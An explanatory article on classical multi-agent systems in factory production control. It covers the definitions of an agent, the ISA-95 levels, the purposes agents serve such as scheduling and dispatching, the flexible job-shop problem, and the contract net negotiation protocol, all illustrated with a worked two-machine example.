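# Classical multi-agent systems in industrial production: purposes, capabilities and standards

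## What an industrial agent is and the factory it works in

An industrial agent is software, sometimes combined with hardware, that represents something in a factory, such as a machine, an order or a workpiece, and decides what it should do next. A multi-agent system is a set of agents that exchange messages to do a job none of them controls alone. Researchers began building these systems for factories in the 1980s as an alternative to the usual arrangement, in which a central program sets the schedule and the rest of the plant carries it out.

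### The shop floor

Production engineers call the place where the work happens the "shop floor", as distinct from the office that plans it. A job is one item or batch that the factory has to make, and it consists of operations such as drilling a hole, milling a face or fitting a bearing. Machines or workers perform the operations, conveyors and forklifts carry workpieces between stations, and buffers hold workpieces that have to wait.

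Factories differ in how much choice this leaves. *An Agent-Oriented Design Methodology for Production Control* (Bussmann, 2003) describes two very different plants. The first is a flexible manufacturing system, in which several computer-controlled machines stand around a circular conveyor. A worker loads a workpiece onto a pallet, which travels from machine to machine until the workpiece has received all its operations. If two workpieces need the same machine, one waits in a buffer. The machines can perform almost any operation that someone has programmed, but they are slow and each piece is expensive. The second plant is an engine assembly line in Stuttgart with about 60 stations, most of them in a row, each performing a single operation in about 60 seconds. The line is fast and each engine is cheap to make, but it can build only one family of engines at one fixed volume. Once the line is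 running, there is little left to decide, whereas in the flexible system a person or a program must decide where each pallet goes next.

Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are rugged industrial computers, control the movements themselves. The glossary entry *programmable logic controller* by NIST, the US standards institute, lists logic, timing, counting and the handling of inputs and outputs among their functions. A PLC repeatedly reads its switches and sensors, runs its program and updates its outputs. Packt's *Understanding the PLC scan cycle* gives the length of one pass in milliseconds. A PLC can start a drill and stop it at the right depth. Deciding which workpiece should be under the drill is a separate task. It belongs to what Bussmann calls "production control", which is choosing, starting and monitoring actions so that the factory achieves its production programme.

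### Levels of factory software

The International Society of Automation (ISA) sorts factory activities into five levels in its ISA-95 standard. The standard dates from the mid-1990s, and ISA (2025) has published a new edition of the part on models and terminology. The time frames below come from *ISA-95*, a short description by the OPC Foundation, an industry body concerned with data exchange.

| Level | Activity | Typical systems | Time frame |
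| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Business planning and logistics | Enterprise resource planning (ERP) | Months to days |
| 3 | Managing production: detailed scheduling, dispatching, tracking, quality, maintenance | Manufacturing execution systems (MES) | Days to seconds |
| 2 | Supervising and controlling the process | PLCs and other controllers | Fractions of a second |
| 1 | Sensing and manipulating the process | Sensors, valves and other actuators | |
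| 0 | The physical process itself | Machinery | |

The meaning of "real time" depends on the level. At level 2 it means a response within a fraction of a second, at level 3 information a few seconds after the event, and at level 4 a figure that arrives daily or a few hours after a shift ends.

Most drawings show the ISA-95 levels as a pyramid, with business software at the top and machinery at the bottom. ISA says the standard does not require a factory's computers and networks to be arranged that way. A factory can therefore use the levels to describe its activities while letting software agents at the same level make decisions directly with each other. Leitão, Karnouskos and colleagues sorted agent applications by ISA-95 level in *Smart Agents in Industrial Cyber–Physical Systems* and found examples from machine control up to business planning, though only a few projects spanned the whole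 range.

### Where central control came under strain

Bussmann calls the classical approach hierarchical and schedule-driven. A scheduler at the top turns the production programme into an abstract timetable. Each level below adds detail until the machine controllers receive individual executable actions. Very little information travels back up. If a unit falls behind, it rearranges its own work without coordinating with neighbouring units, and any problem it cannot fix this way remains until the next scheduling run.

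This works very well as long as everything goes to plan. But if a drill breaks at ten o'clock, the workpieces due at the milling machine at twenty past do not arrive, and the mill stands idle because the plant has kept its buffers small to save money. When the drill runs again, the late workpieces reach the mill together with those scheduled for that time, and the assembly station downstream also runs out of work. Full use of machines and small buffers make the timetable efficient, but they also let a disturbance spread from station to station. Bussmann cites a saying among foremen, recorded by the American researcher H. Van Dyke Parunak in 1987, that the front office's schedules are out of date the moment they reach the floor.

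Product variety added to the difficulty. By the time Bussmann was writing, customers expected more variants and faster model changes, order volumes fluctuated, and companies wanted to invest less in each plant. Vogel-Heuser (2016), in *Agent based technologies for flexible automated manufacturing systems (AbaMS)*, attributes part of the difficulty to the software, because engineers fix its structure and behaviour before the plant runs, and its components depend on one another so heavily that one failure can stop the whole system. She wants software that can react to situations its designers did not specifically plan for.

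A plant with generous buffers, or one that recomputes its timetable every few minutes, will absorb many disturbances, so Bussmann's claim that the classical approach "fails completely" once a disturbance occurs is too strong as a general claim. But the mechanism he describes is real, and his remedy follows from it. He proposes that the top of the hierarchy set goals instead of timetables. The units below should choose their own actions, consult their neighbours when something goes wrong, and commit to actions as late as they can, so that fewer events can make a decision out of date before it is carried out.

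That idea was nearly twenty years old by then. Research on distributed artificial intelligence, which split problem-solving among several programs, had started around 1980. An early product was the contract net, a protocol in which a manager announces a task, contractors bid for it and the manager awards it. In 1985 Michael Shaw and Andrew Whinston proposed similar bidding for flexible manufacturing, with manufacturing cells competing for tasks. Parunak applied the contract net to factory control in YAMS (Yet Another Manufacturing System), which modelled the factory as a hierarchy of units that negotiated over work. In the same decade, József Hatvany, Neil Duffie and others argued for cooperation among more or less equal controllers, an arrangement called a heterarchy.

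### Definitions

In his widely used textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge notes that there is no agreed definition of an agent, although most people accept that autonomy is central. He broadly defines an agent as a computer system that is situated in some environment and can act autonomously there to meet its design objectives. By autonomy he means that the system acts without the intervention of humans or other systems and controls both its internal state and its behaviour.

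He adapted this from earlier work with Nicholas Jennings. Reinpold, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Comparison of Software Agents and Digital Twins*, quote a 1998 version by Jennings and co-authors that contains one more word: the action has to be "flexible". Wooldridge uses that word to mark off *intelligent* agents, and he spells out three requirements:

- reactivity: the agent perceives its environment and responds in time to changes in it;
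- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of its goals;
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people.

Of these, social ability is easy to underrate. Wooldridge uses the term to mean getting something done with the help of others who have their own goals, which may require negotiating with them or paying them. He does not count the routine exchange of data between computers.

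Automation engineers have a definition closer to the machine, in guideline VDI/VDE 2653 from the German associations of engineers (VDI) and of electrical engineers (VDE). *Agent-based Concepts for Manufacturing Automation* (Göhner and Weyrich, 2014) reproduces its wording, in which an agent is an "encapsulated (hardware / software) entity with specified objectives". The agent tries to reach these objectives through autonomous behaviour, interacting with its environment and with other agents. Encapsulated means that the agent controls access to its state, strategies and objectives, which are not visible from outside. Under the guideline, an agent should also keep its internal state throughout its life cycle, and its autonomy is limited to a "scope of action". For example, an agent for a drilling machine might be free to choose its next job but not the depth of the hole.

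*Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes a narrower definition from the guideline, that of a "technical agent", whose objectives must concern the control of a technical system or part of one. A program that buys steel on the internet is an agent under Wooldridge's definition but not a technical agent under this one.

The guideline defines a multi-agent system as a set of agents that interact to fulfil one or more tasks. It adds that the platform on which agents run is not itself a multi-agent system, a distinction that is useful when a vendor sells one as the other. The committee had reason to be explicit, because even the 2018 edition, VDI/VDE's *Agentensysteme in der Automatisierungstechnik* (2018), stated that industrial automation had no standard concept of an agent and, with few exceptions, hardly used the technology.

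### Borderline cases

Definitions this general need trying out on things that nearly fit.

A thermostat senses the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off. Wooldridge accepts it as an agent, along with any other control system. The textbook section *Agents Situated in Environments* does too, because the device has preferences embedded in it. Peter Stone's lecture slides use the thermostat to test a rival definition by Franklin and Graesser, which requires an agent to pursue "its own agenda", but people dispute whether a thermostat has one. Reinpold and colleagues offer a more workable test. A proactive system selects its actions according to an explicit goal, whereas a simple if-then controller has only the implicit objective its designer had in mind. By that test the thermostat is only reactive. It also has no other agents to deal with, so the guideline's definition, read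 literally, excludes it.

An ordinary PLC program is similar, but has hundreds of rules instead of two. It reacts quickly and reliably, and a programmer specified each reaction beforehand. However, whether a program is an agent does not depend on whether it runs on a PLC. Vogel-Heuser's group at the Technical University of Munich has written agents in IEC 61131-3, the standard family of PLC languages. One of their designs keeps a model of how the plant's sensors relate to each other, and when a sensor fails, it can substitute a value calculated from the others. This software reasonably fits the description of an agent because it detects a fault, uses its own knowledge to find a replacement and continues towards its objective.

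The central scheduler is harder to classify. If it runs once a night, it takes in orders and machine data and produces a timetable. Wooldridge calls such a program functional, because it computes an output from an input, as a compiler does, and assumes that the world won't change while it runs. Few people would call it an agent. But if the same program runs all day, monitors the shop floor, and revises and issues the timetable whenever it detects a reason to, it meets Wooldridge's definition of an agent, because it senses, acts and pursues an objective without being prompted. The factory still has no multi-agent system, because the machine controllers under the scheduler cannot refuse a job, as machine agents could. Wooldridge makes the same distinction between agents and the "objects" of ordinary programming. Once an object has made a function public, any other object can invoke it, and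 the object that owns it cannot control whether it runs.

Digital twins cause the most confusion today about what counts as an agent. A digital twin is a data model kept in step with a physical asset. Reinpold and colleagues, building on definitions by Tao and by Kritzinger, describe it as representing the asset's fixed properties, dynamic behaviour and current condition throughout its life cycle. They distinguish two roles. In the passive role, data flows only from the asset to the model, and people use the model for monitoring or analysis. In the active role, data flows both ways and the twin controls the asset. A passive twin of a milling machine is not an agent because it does not act on its environment. An active twin that decides by itself to slow the spindle when a bearing runs hot is very hard to distinguish from an agent, and Reinpold and colleagues concluded from their review of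 published applications that no definitive distinction between twins and agents is possible. Twins and agents also work well together, because the twin can supply the knowledge the agent uses to make decisions.

These cases show that Wooldridge's basic definition is too broad to identify what is special about factory agents. They are distinguished mainly by the additional requirements, above all that the software should choose between real alternatives to meet a goal and should deal with others that can refuse its requests. Both requirements have a drawback. Göhner and Weyrich, who favour the technology, say its major weakness is that nobody can determine in advance how a multi-agent system will behave, since its decisions result from the interaction of autonomous parts. This is unacceptable in many plants for reasons of safety and security. In such cases, they report, engineers use agents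 to work out a control scheme at the design stage, then analyse it and build it with conventional means.

### Purpose, capability and property

Descriptions of agents use the words "scheduling", "negotiating" and "sociable", often in the same sentence, but each word describes a different aspect of an agent. Reinpold and colleagues distinguish these aspects using terms from systems engineering.

A purpose is what people use the system to achieve. The nine categories in their list are scheduling, planning, dispatching, control, monitoring, diagnosis and fault management, user assistance, virtual commissioning (testing a controller against a simulated machine) and process optimisation.

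A capability is a specific thing the system can do to achieve its purpose. One of the 26 they identified is negotiation. They count a system as able to negotiate if it can reach mutually acceptable agreements with other systems whose interests may conflict with its own.

A property is a broad quality that groups capabilities. In one classification, the four properties are autonomy, intelligence, sociability and fidelity, which is how accurately a model reproduces the physical thing. Sociability includes negotiation, coordination, cooperation and more basic forms of interaction.

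Separating purposes, capabilities and properties is useful because none of them can replace another. A central optimiser and a group of bidding agents may share the purpose of scheduling, but only the agents negotiate. A single capability can contribute to more than one property. Decision-making, for example, contributes to both autonomy and intelligence. Reinpold and colleagues also separate these two properties, because a system can be intelligent and still fully controllable from outside, which contradicts the usual meaning of autonomy.

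### Two machines and two jobs

A small factory is enough to show most of what agents do. It has two machines, A and B, that can both drill, and two jobs that each need one drilling operation. Each machine handles one job at a time, and both jobs are ready at the start.

| | On machine A | On machine B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job 1 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Job 2 | 4 minutes | 12 minutes |

A central scheduler would read the whole table and assign the jobs. In an agent version, following a pattern that Göhner and Weyrich describe, each job has a job agent that tries to get the best result for its own order, and each machine has a machine agent that tries to keep its machine busy. The job agents' goals conflict because both jobs run fastest on A. Moving to B would add one minute of drilling for job 1 and eight minutes for job 2.

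## Planning, scheduling, dispatching and control

Planning establishes which jobs a factory will do and what each requires, for example two jobs that each need a drilled hole. Scheduling then divides the available machines, say two, between those jobs. Dispatching happens later, when a machine becomes free and a person or program picks the next workpiece. Control comes last and operates the machine, for example by lowering the drill.

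Reinpold and colleagues took these four categories from two earlier works. Colombo (1998), in *Development and Implementation of Hierarchical Control Structures of Flexible Production Systems*, modelled factories with Petri nets, which are diagrams of states and events with an exact mathematical meaning. He used the models to control a plant directly or to generate PLC programs. Leitão (2009), in *Agent-based distributed manufacturing control*, surveyed the literature on factory control by agents. Reinpold and colleagues treated the building blocks of a control architecture as purposes, and the four categories still reflect a hierarchy. Planning normally comes first and sets limits for scheduling, followed by dispatching and then control. Agent systems often combine two of these steps, so the categories need to be distinguished carefully.

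### The four definitions

| Purpose | Question it answers | Time horizon | Inputs | Outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | What do we make, how much, by when, and with which operations and resources? | Days to months | Demand, product designs, available resources | Quantities, due dates, operations and the resources for them |
| Scheduling | Which resource does what, and at what time? | Days or weeks ahead | The plan, the capacity of the resources | A timetable |
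| Dispatching | What does this resource do next? | While the job is on the shop floor | Released jobs, any existing timetable, the current state of the resources | The next job for a resource |
| Control | Which signal goes to the actuator now? | Real time | Sensor signals | Actuator signals |

The definitions follow Reinpold and colleagues. The planning horizon comes from *Application of agent technology in manufacturing control* (de Boer, 2016), a student's literature survey that describes a diagram by Colombo. In that diagram, the horizon shrinks from months or days in planning to seconds at the machine. The horizons of planning and scheduling overlap, so we cannot tell from the date of a decision whether it is planning or scheduling. For example, deciding a week ahead to produce 200 pumps is planning, while deciding that same day to put the first pump housing on the lathe at 8:15 next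 Monday is scheduling.

Process planning is the engineering part of planning. It involves choosing the raw material, the sequence of operations, the type of machine, the tools and the cutting speeds, then estimating how long everything will take. Leitão's doctoral thesis, *An Agile and Adaptive Holonic Architecture for Manufacturing Control* (2004), describes an architecture in which an agent for each product works out alternative routes through the factory. Leitão calls his agents holons, meaning units that are complete in themselves and also parts of something larger.

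In scheduling, order agents and machine agents usually work out the allocation among themselves, often by bidding. In Leitão's version, a task holon for each order draws up the allocation and supervises its execution, while an operational holon for each machine responds to the task holon's announcements. He adds supervisor holons to introduce some hierarchy. He argues that without hierarchy the system responds well to disturbances, but each agent has only part of the information, so the overall result may suffer.

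Agents suit dispatching particularly well when nobody can know the relevant facts in advance. De Boer describes a General Motors plant that had to distribute trucks among painting booths. A truck's colour became known only when it came off the line, every colour change wasted paint, and booths kept breaking down or losing staff to illness, so scheduling the booths beforehand was nearly impossible. The plant gave each booth an agent that competed for trucks as they arrived, based on the booth's current colour, its workload and whether it was working properly.

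Agents are also used for control, as the table defines it. Reinpold and colleagues found this purpose evenly spread between agents and digital twins. The agents typically run on separate computers from the control devices.

The literature also uses the word "control" for many tasks other than moving actuators. Bussmann leaves the execution of actions out of "production control" because, he argues, existing control technology can handle it. In the terms of the table, his production control combines scheduling, dispatching and monitoring. Leitão's "manufacturing control" is broader. It covers short-term process planning, scheduling, execution of the plan and the handling of deadlocks, such as two pallets each waiting for the place that the other occupies. A reader can therefore tell the purpose of an "agent-based control system" only from what its agents decide.

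### The flexible job shop

Of the four purposes, only scheduling has a standard mathematical form. A job shop is a factory that makes small quantities of many different products, each with its own route through the machines. In a *flexible* job shop, more than one machine may be able to perform an operation, so the scheduler has to choose the machine as well as the time.

The problem starts from a set of jobs, each with a list of operations in a fixed order, and a set of machines. For each operation *o* there is a set *E*(*o*) of eligible machines. If machine *m* is eligible, *p*(*o*, *m*) is the time that operation *o* takes on it. A schedule gives every operation a machine *m*(*o*) and a start time *s*(*o*) of zero or later. Once an operation has started, it runs without interruption and ends at

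*c*(*o*) = *s*(*o*) + *p*(*o*, *m*(*o*)).

A schedule is valid if it meets these conditions:

- Eligibility: *m*(*o*) belongs to *E*(*o*) for every operation.
- Order: if *o* comes before *o′* in the same job, then *s*(*o′*) ≥ *c*(*o*).
- No overlap: if *o* and *o′* are different operations on the same machine, then either *s*(*o′*) ≥ *c*(*o*) or *s*(*o*) ≥ *c*(*o′*).

The makespan is the largest *c*(*o*), that is, the time at which the last operation ends. The task is to find a valid schedule with the smallest makespan.

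Leitão's thesis contains a similar model and shows how to determine the eligible sets. Each operation has a list of requirements and each machine has a list of skills, and a machine is eligible if its skills include every requirement. This suits agents because a machine agent can check its own eligibility without knowing anything about the other machines.

Leitão's model is also more general about the order of operations. Some operations can be done in any order, and some features can be made in more than one way. He represents both with a type of graph due to Cho and Wysk, in which a job must go through every branch of an "and" split, in any order, but only one branch of an "or" split.

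Makespan is only one possible objective. Leitão lists others, including the number of items finished per hour, the amount of half-finished work on the floor and the average lateness of orders. A schedule that is best by one of these measures can be poor by another.

### Why large instances are hard

A common way to explain the difficulty is to count the possible sequences. One machine can process four jobs in 4! = 24 different sequences and ten jobs in 10! = 3,628,800. If ten jobs must each visit three machines, every machine has its own sequence, which gives (10!)³ or about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations. Leitão calculates that a 3 GHz computer examining one combination per clock cycle would need 505 years to go through them. With 12 jobs and 10 machines, the number is about 6.4 × 10⁸⁶. The formula includes combinations that the order of operations rules out, but a flexible job shop adds a choice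 of machine for every operation, so the true number is still too large to search exhaustively.

I would not judge a problem's difficulty by its number of candidate solutions alone, though, because a problem can have an enormous number of them and still be easy to solve.

If all ten jobs are ready at the start and there is only one machine, every one of the 3,628,800 sequences has the same makespan, because the machine has the same total work to do in any order.

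A better argument uses two identical drilling machines and, say, forty jobs with one operation each. The makespan cannot be less than half the total drilling time, and a schedule can reach that limit exactly when the forty drilling times can be split into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether they can is the partition problem, which is NP-hard. In practice, this means that nobody knows a method that solves every instance in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the instance's size. ("NP" stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial" as in Leitão's thesis.) The flexible job shop contains the partition problem as a special case, so it is at least as hard.

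This result applies to the worst case. A good solver can discard whole families of schedules without checking each one, and it will often find the optimum for a problem of modest size. For larger problems, engineers use rules of thumb, genetic algorithms or methods that start from one schedule and improve it by small changes. These usually give a good schedule, but often no proof that it is the best. Dividing the work among agents does not remove the difficulty, because together they must solve the same problem and each has less information. The case for agents has to rest on other advantages, such as how quickly they produce an acceptable schedule after something changes.

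### The two-machine example solved

With two jobs and two machines, we can try every assignment. Each job has one operation and can go to either machine, so there are four.

| Job 1 on | Job 2 on | Makespan | Total drilling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | A | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| A | B | 12 minutes | 16 minutes |
| B | A | 5 minutes | 9 minutes |
| B | B | 17 minutes | 17 minutes |

The best schedule puts job 1 on B and job 2 on A, with a makespan of 5 minutes. No schedule can finish sooner, because either job takes at least 5 minutes on B, and running both on A takes 8 minutes.

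This solution runs job 1 on a slower machine, so total drilling time is one minute longer than if both jobs ran on A. A factory might prefer the 8-minute schedule if machine time is expensive or delivery dates are tight. For example, if job 1 is due after 4 minutes and job 2 after 8, running them on A in that order delivers both on time, whereas the 5-minute schedule delivers job 1 a minute late.

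The example also shows how dispatching can go wrong when the dispatcher considers only the next step. Under a rule that no machine may stand idle while a job is waiting, if A takes job 1, B has to take job 2, and the makespan is 12 minutes. A more sensible rule assigns each job in turn to the machine that will finish it soonest. If job 1 is assigned first, it goes to A, and job 2 waits for A because it would finish later on B, so the makespan is 8 minutes. If job 2 is assigned first, it goes to A and job 1 goes to B, which is the optimum. The rule does not specify which job to assign first.

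### The other five purposes

Monitoring supplies the information that planning, scheduling, dispatching and control need. It covers the state of the machines and the progress of operations, and may also cover machine health or process parameters. Reinpold and colleagues describe it as a feedback loop through which information from the shop floor can improve the other four activities.

Diagnosis and fault management looks for the source of abnormal behaviour and determines a suitable reaction. Reinpold and colleagues include predictive maintenance, which means servicing a part before it fails. In De Boer's survey, monitoring ends and diagnosis begins once a program has detected an abnormality. For example, monitoring detects that a spindle is running hot, and diagnosis then traces the heat to a worn bearing.

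User assistance means that a program proactively helps a person with a problem, which can belong to any of the other categories. For example, Reinpold and colleagues discuss a system by Marks and co-authors that combines planning with user assistance. Its agents search for ways to adapt the machines to a new order, compare the options by performance figures and negotiate a shortlist, from which a human operator chooses.

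In virtual commissioning, engineers connect a virtual model of a machine to a real controller, or to a suitable model of one, and check how both behave. This lets them find mistakes before a real machine is at risk.

Reinpold and colleagues use "process optimisation" to mean improving the design of a new resource or the performance of an existing one, with the emphasis on electrical, mechanical, chemical or biological processes. It might involve changing a process parameter or replacing a component. This is different from optimising a schedule. In the two-machine factory, moving job 1 from A to B is scheduling, whereas fitting B with a better spindle, so that job 2 takes 4 minutes there instead of 12, is process optimisation. The new spindle would reduce the best possible makespan from 5 minutes to 4, with job 1 on A and job 2 on B.

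### Borders between the purposes

Reinpold and colleagues say that scheduling takes place well ahead of production, while dispatching deals with released jobs based on the current state of the resources. If a machine breaks down with jobs already on the shop floor and a program rearranges the remaining work, that is dispatching under a literal reading of these definitions. This holds even if the program computes new start times for every remaining operation and so produces a schedule.

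Leitão's thesis groups the reaction to disturbances with dispatching, as part of executing the plan, but also describes the response to a machine failure as "re-scheduling". An earlier paper, *Holonic adaptive production control systems* (Leitão, 2002), called for "dynamic, distributed scheduling" to cope with disturbances. Even the classical hierarchy that Bussmann criticises includes some local rescheduling during production.

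It seems better to distinguish dispatching from scheduling by a program's output than by its timing. A program is dispatching if it only chooses the next job for a free machine, and scheduling if it issues a revised timetable, even within a second of the breakdown. Finding out why A failed and how to get it running again is part of fault management. This reading departs slightly from the "days or even weeks" in Reinpold and colleagues' definition, but that phrase fits a factory with a nightly scheduling run better than one whose agents revise their commitments all day.

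Planned reconfiguration is a different kind of borderline case. Reconfiguring a plant means changing its machines, tools or layout, perhaps to make a new product. Reinpold and colleagues stipulate that planning such changes counts as planning. A possible justification comes from the job-shop model, in which a scheduler takes the eligible machines *E*(*o*) and the processing times *p*(*o*, *m*) as given. Reconfiguration changes these inputs. If the factory fits machine B with a milling head, B becomes eligible for milling operations in every later schedule. The decision therefore belongs with the choice of operations and resources, before scheduling begins. However, the stipulation covers only the planning of the change. An agent that switches a machine to another tool mid-shift because the next job needs it is doing something much closer to dispatching.

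The boundary between process planning and scheduling matters most in practice, and the sources disagree about which of the two includes choosing the machine. Reinpold and colleagues, following Colombo, treat the assignment of resources to operations as part of planning. Leitão's thesis treats it as part of scheduling, with the final assignment made while the plan is being executed. Solving a flexible job shop problem means choosing machines and times together, so by the first definition it combines planning and scheduling.

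Separating process planning from scheduling can lengthen production time. In the two-machine factory, a process planner who knows the drilling times but not what else is in the queue would naturally send each job to its fastest machine, which is A in both cases. The scheduler can then choose only the order of the jobs on A, and the best possible schedule takes 8 minutes. The plan has already ruled out the 5-minute schedule, although the planner and the scheduler have each done their own task correctly.

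Solving the two problems together keeps that schedule available but enlarges the search. Ten operations with two eligible machines each allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 assignments, even before sequencing. The combined problem also needs up-to-date information about machine loads, which a process planner working weeks in advance cannot have. As a practical compromise, the planner can pass on several acceptable routes and the scheduler can choose among them. De Boer reports that Shen and co-authors define scheduling this way, as selecting among alternative plans as well as assigning resources and times. Leitão's product holons, which include alternative routes, fit the same pattern. Such a system serves both planning and scheduling, so crediting it with only one would be arbitrary.

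## Negotiation

A central scheduler can find the 5-minute schedule for the two-machine factory by comparing four assignments in one table. Agents have no shared table, and each machine agent stores only its own drilling times and queue, so the job agents have to request this information. They usually do so through the contract net, which Smith (1980) set out in *The Contract Net Protocol*. He designed it for networks of computers that divide a large problem among themselves, and tested it on a simulated sensor network that maps vehicle traffic.

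### Smith's contract net

A computer, or node, that has a task to delegate becomes the manager of that task, and the node that carries it out becomes the contractor. Neither role is permanent. A contractor can split its task and announce the pieces, becoming the manager of those pieces.

The manager begins by announcing a task to every node or to only a few. The announcement briefly describes the task and gives the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain, and a deadline. In Smith's example, a node with computing power but no sensors announces that it needs signal data. A bidder must have a sensor and be in area A, and its bid must give its position and list its sensors.

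Each node that receives the announcement checks whether it is eligible to bid. Ineligible nodes do not reply, which saves messages, and eligible nodes rank the task against the other announcements they have received. In Smith's implementation, only idle nodes bid, and they submit at most one bid at a time. The sensor nodes prefer the nearest manager, so they delay their bids until just before the deadline in case a nearer one announces a task.

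The manager ranks the bids as they arrive. It can award the contract as soon as a bid is good enough, or wait for the deadline and take the best. If it has received no bids, it can announce the task again. The award message contains whatever the contractor needs to begin. The contractor may send interim reports, and it sends a final report with the result when the work is done. The manager can cancel the contract, and it can announce the task again if a contractor breaks down.

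Smith chose some of these rules to limit message traffic. Bids are binding, and a node may have several outstanding, so it may win more contracts than it can start at once and have to queue them. Letting nodes refuse awards would prevent this but would require at least one more message per contract. Losing bidders receive no notice, because notifying them would add many messages if each task attracts several bids.

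A manager that receives no bids also cannot tell whether the nodes are busy, prefer other tasks or are ineligible. Smith therefore lets the manager demand an immediate answer. If the nodes are busy, it can try again later, but if they are all ineligible, it has to relax its eligibility conditions. When the whole network is busy, announcements mostly go unanswered, so idle nodes advertise themselves to managers instead.

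Shaw and Whinston (1987), in *A Distributed Knowledge-Based Approach to Flexible Automation*, applied the protocol to factories made up of cells, small groups of machines under one host computer. In their worked example, a job has two tasks that can run in parallel and a third that needs the results of both. Cell 2 wins one of the parallel tasks and finishes it in 9 time units, while cell 4 finishes the other in 8. Cell 2, acting as manager, announces the third task only after both are done. Cells 3, 4 and 5 bid 9, 8 and 4, and cell 5 wins with the lowest bid. The job takes 13 time units of processing, plus two rounds of bidding, awarding and transport. Announcing the third task this late lets the bids reflect the cells' current state, but the finished parts have to wait during the bidding.

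### The FIPA version

FIPA, a standards body for agent software, turned the contract net into a formal specification. FIPA (2001) lists a preliminary version from August 2000, and FIPA (2002) made the protocol a standard in December 2002. The manager is now the "initiator" and the potential contractors are "participants". They exchange these messages:

| Message | Sender | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
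| Call for proposals | Initiator | Here is a task, with my conditions and a deadline |
| Propose | Participant | I will do it on these terms, such as a price or finish time |
| Refuse | Participant | I will not make a proposal |
| Accept proposal | Initiator | You have the task |
| Reject proposal | Initiator | You do not have the task |
| Inform | Participant | The task is done, possibly with the result |
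| Failure | Participant | I could not complete the task |

The deadline keeps the initiator from waiting indefinitely for a participant that has crashed. The initiator automatically rejects late proposals and may accept one, several or none of those that arrive on time. Proposals are binding, as in Smith's version.

If an initiator calls on *n* machines, all of them propose and one wins, the negotiation takes *n* calls, *n* proposals, *n* acceptances or rejections and one final report, or 3*n* + 1 messages. Each machine that refuses instead of proposing saves one message, because it needs no rejection. The two-machine factory needs 7 messages per job, and a factory with 10 machines needs 3,100 to assign 100 operations.

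Smith's version leaves out the *n* − 1 rejections, so it takes 2*n* + 2 messages if the manager addresses each node separately. In a factory, rejections are probably worth sending, because a machine agent that has made a binding offer must keep the offered time free until it knows the outcome.

### Checking the protocol

In *Verifying the Contract Net Protocol*, Paurobally, Cunningham and Jennings (2004) found several faults in an earlier description of the contract net as a Petri net. If every contractor refuses, the system deadlocks, because the manager needs at least one proposal before it can finish or issue a new call. The diagram also allows the manager to accept and reject the same proposal, and to send an acceptance to a contractor that has not made a proposal. If some winning contractors succeed and others fail, the diagram does not define whether the process as a whole has succeeded.

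Paurobally and colleagues then rewrote the protocol in a logic for reasoning about what is true after a program has run. In their version, a running process can time out at any point, and a closed process must be in a defined end state: the winners have reported success or failure, the process has timed out, the manager has cancelled it, or everyone has refused. They proved that this version terminates and that the beliefs of the manager and the contractors are consistent with each other.

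The proofs assume that messages arrive and that agents are sincere, so they do not cover cases where a plant network loses an acceptance message. FIPA also leaves out several practical problems, including messages that cross in transit, the effects of cancelling an action, and nested protocols. Nesting is common in factories, where a contractor that subcontracts part of its task starts a second contract net within the first.

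Negotiation in Shaw and Whinston's design may never terminate. Under their rules, a manager that has received no bids by the deadline announces the task again. If no cell in the factory can do the task, the manager keeps announcing it indefinitely unless the designer adds something like Smith's "ineligible" reply. Shaw and Whinston proved that their Petri net and their rule-based program go through the same sequences of steps, which shows that the program follows the design but not that the negotiation always ends.

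### One job at a time

None of these proofs concerns the quality of the schedule. The two-machine factory illustrates what the protocol produces. Each job agent holds an auction and awards its job to the machine that offers the earliest finish, starting with job 1.

| Auction | Bid from A | Bid from B | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job 1 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes | A |
| Job 2 | 8 minutes | 12 minutes | A |

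The auctions give the same 8-minute makespan as the dispatching rule that assigns each job in turn to the machine that will finish it soonest. Every bid was correct, and each job agent chose the best offer it had. But awarding A to job 1 saves that job one minute and delays job 2 by four minutes, and no message in the first auction contains that delay.

As with that rule, starting with job 2 would lead to the optimum. But a factory may announce jobs in the sequence in which orders arrive.

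The loss would be larger if B needed only a few seconds more than A for job 1. The auctions would still produce an 8-minute schedule, while the optimum would fall to just over 4 minutes. Smith's rule that only idle nodes may bid can also make the result worse. With A busy on job 1, the only bid for job 2 would be B's 12 minutes, and the job agent would need a way to determine that waiting for A was better.

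The result also depends on what the machines bid. If they bid their processing time and ignore the queue, A wins both jobs in either order, because it is never slower than B. Shaw and Whinston used such bids in their example, but reported that the earliest finish time generally works better, based on Shaw's simulations. They calculate finish time as the sum of travel time, expected waiting time and processing time.

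Smith described the contract net protocol as best suited to problems that split into relatively independent subtasks and need little global information, but two jobs that need the same machine are not independent. In *Manufacturing Experience with the Contract Net*, a chapter from the 1980s reissued in 2012, Parunak likewise noted that the factory floor differs from the domains in which engineers had previously used contract nets.

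### Looking further ahead

An obvious remedy is to auction both jobs together. Machine A would bid 4 minutes for either job alone and 8 for the pair. Machine B would bid 5 minutes for the first job, 12 for the second and 17 for the pair. The auctioneer can then compare all four assignments and find the 5-minute schedule.

The number of possible joint bids grows rapidly with the number of jobs. Each machine can bid on 1,023 combinations of 10 jobs, but about 1.1 trillion combinations of 40. Choosing the best set of bids is as hard as the scheduling problem the agents were supposed to divide up. Joint bidding works well for small groups of jobs, but the larger the group, the more the auctioneer resembles a central scheduler.

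Another option is to hold several rounds, as in FIPA's iterated contract net, where the initiator can drop some bidders and send the others a revised call. Simply repeating job 1's auction changes nothing, because A still needs 4 minutes and B still needs 5. For another round to help, the new bids must also reflect the other job. Suppose both job agents call for proposals at once, and A quotes each of them 8 minutes, the finish time of whichever job comes second. Job 1's agent then chooses B at 5 minutes. Job 2's agent stays with A, because B would take 12 minutes, and A can start job 2 immediately, which gives the optimal schedule. But if A quotes 4 minutes for job 1 and 8 for job 2, both jobs stay with A and the makespan is again 8 minutes.

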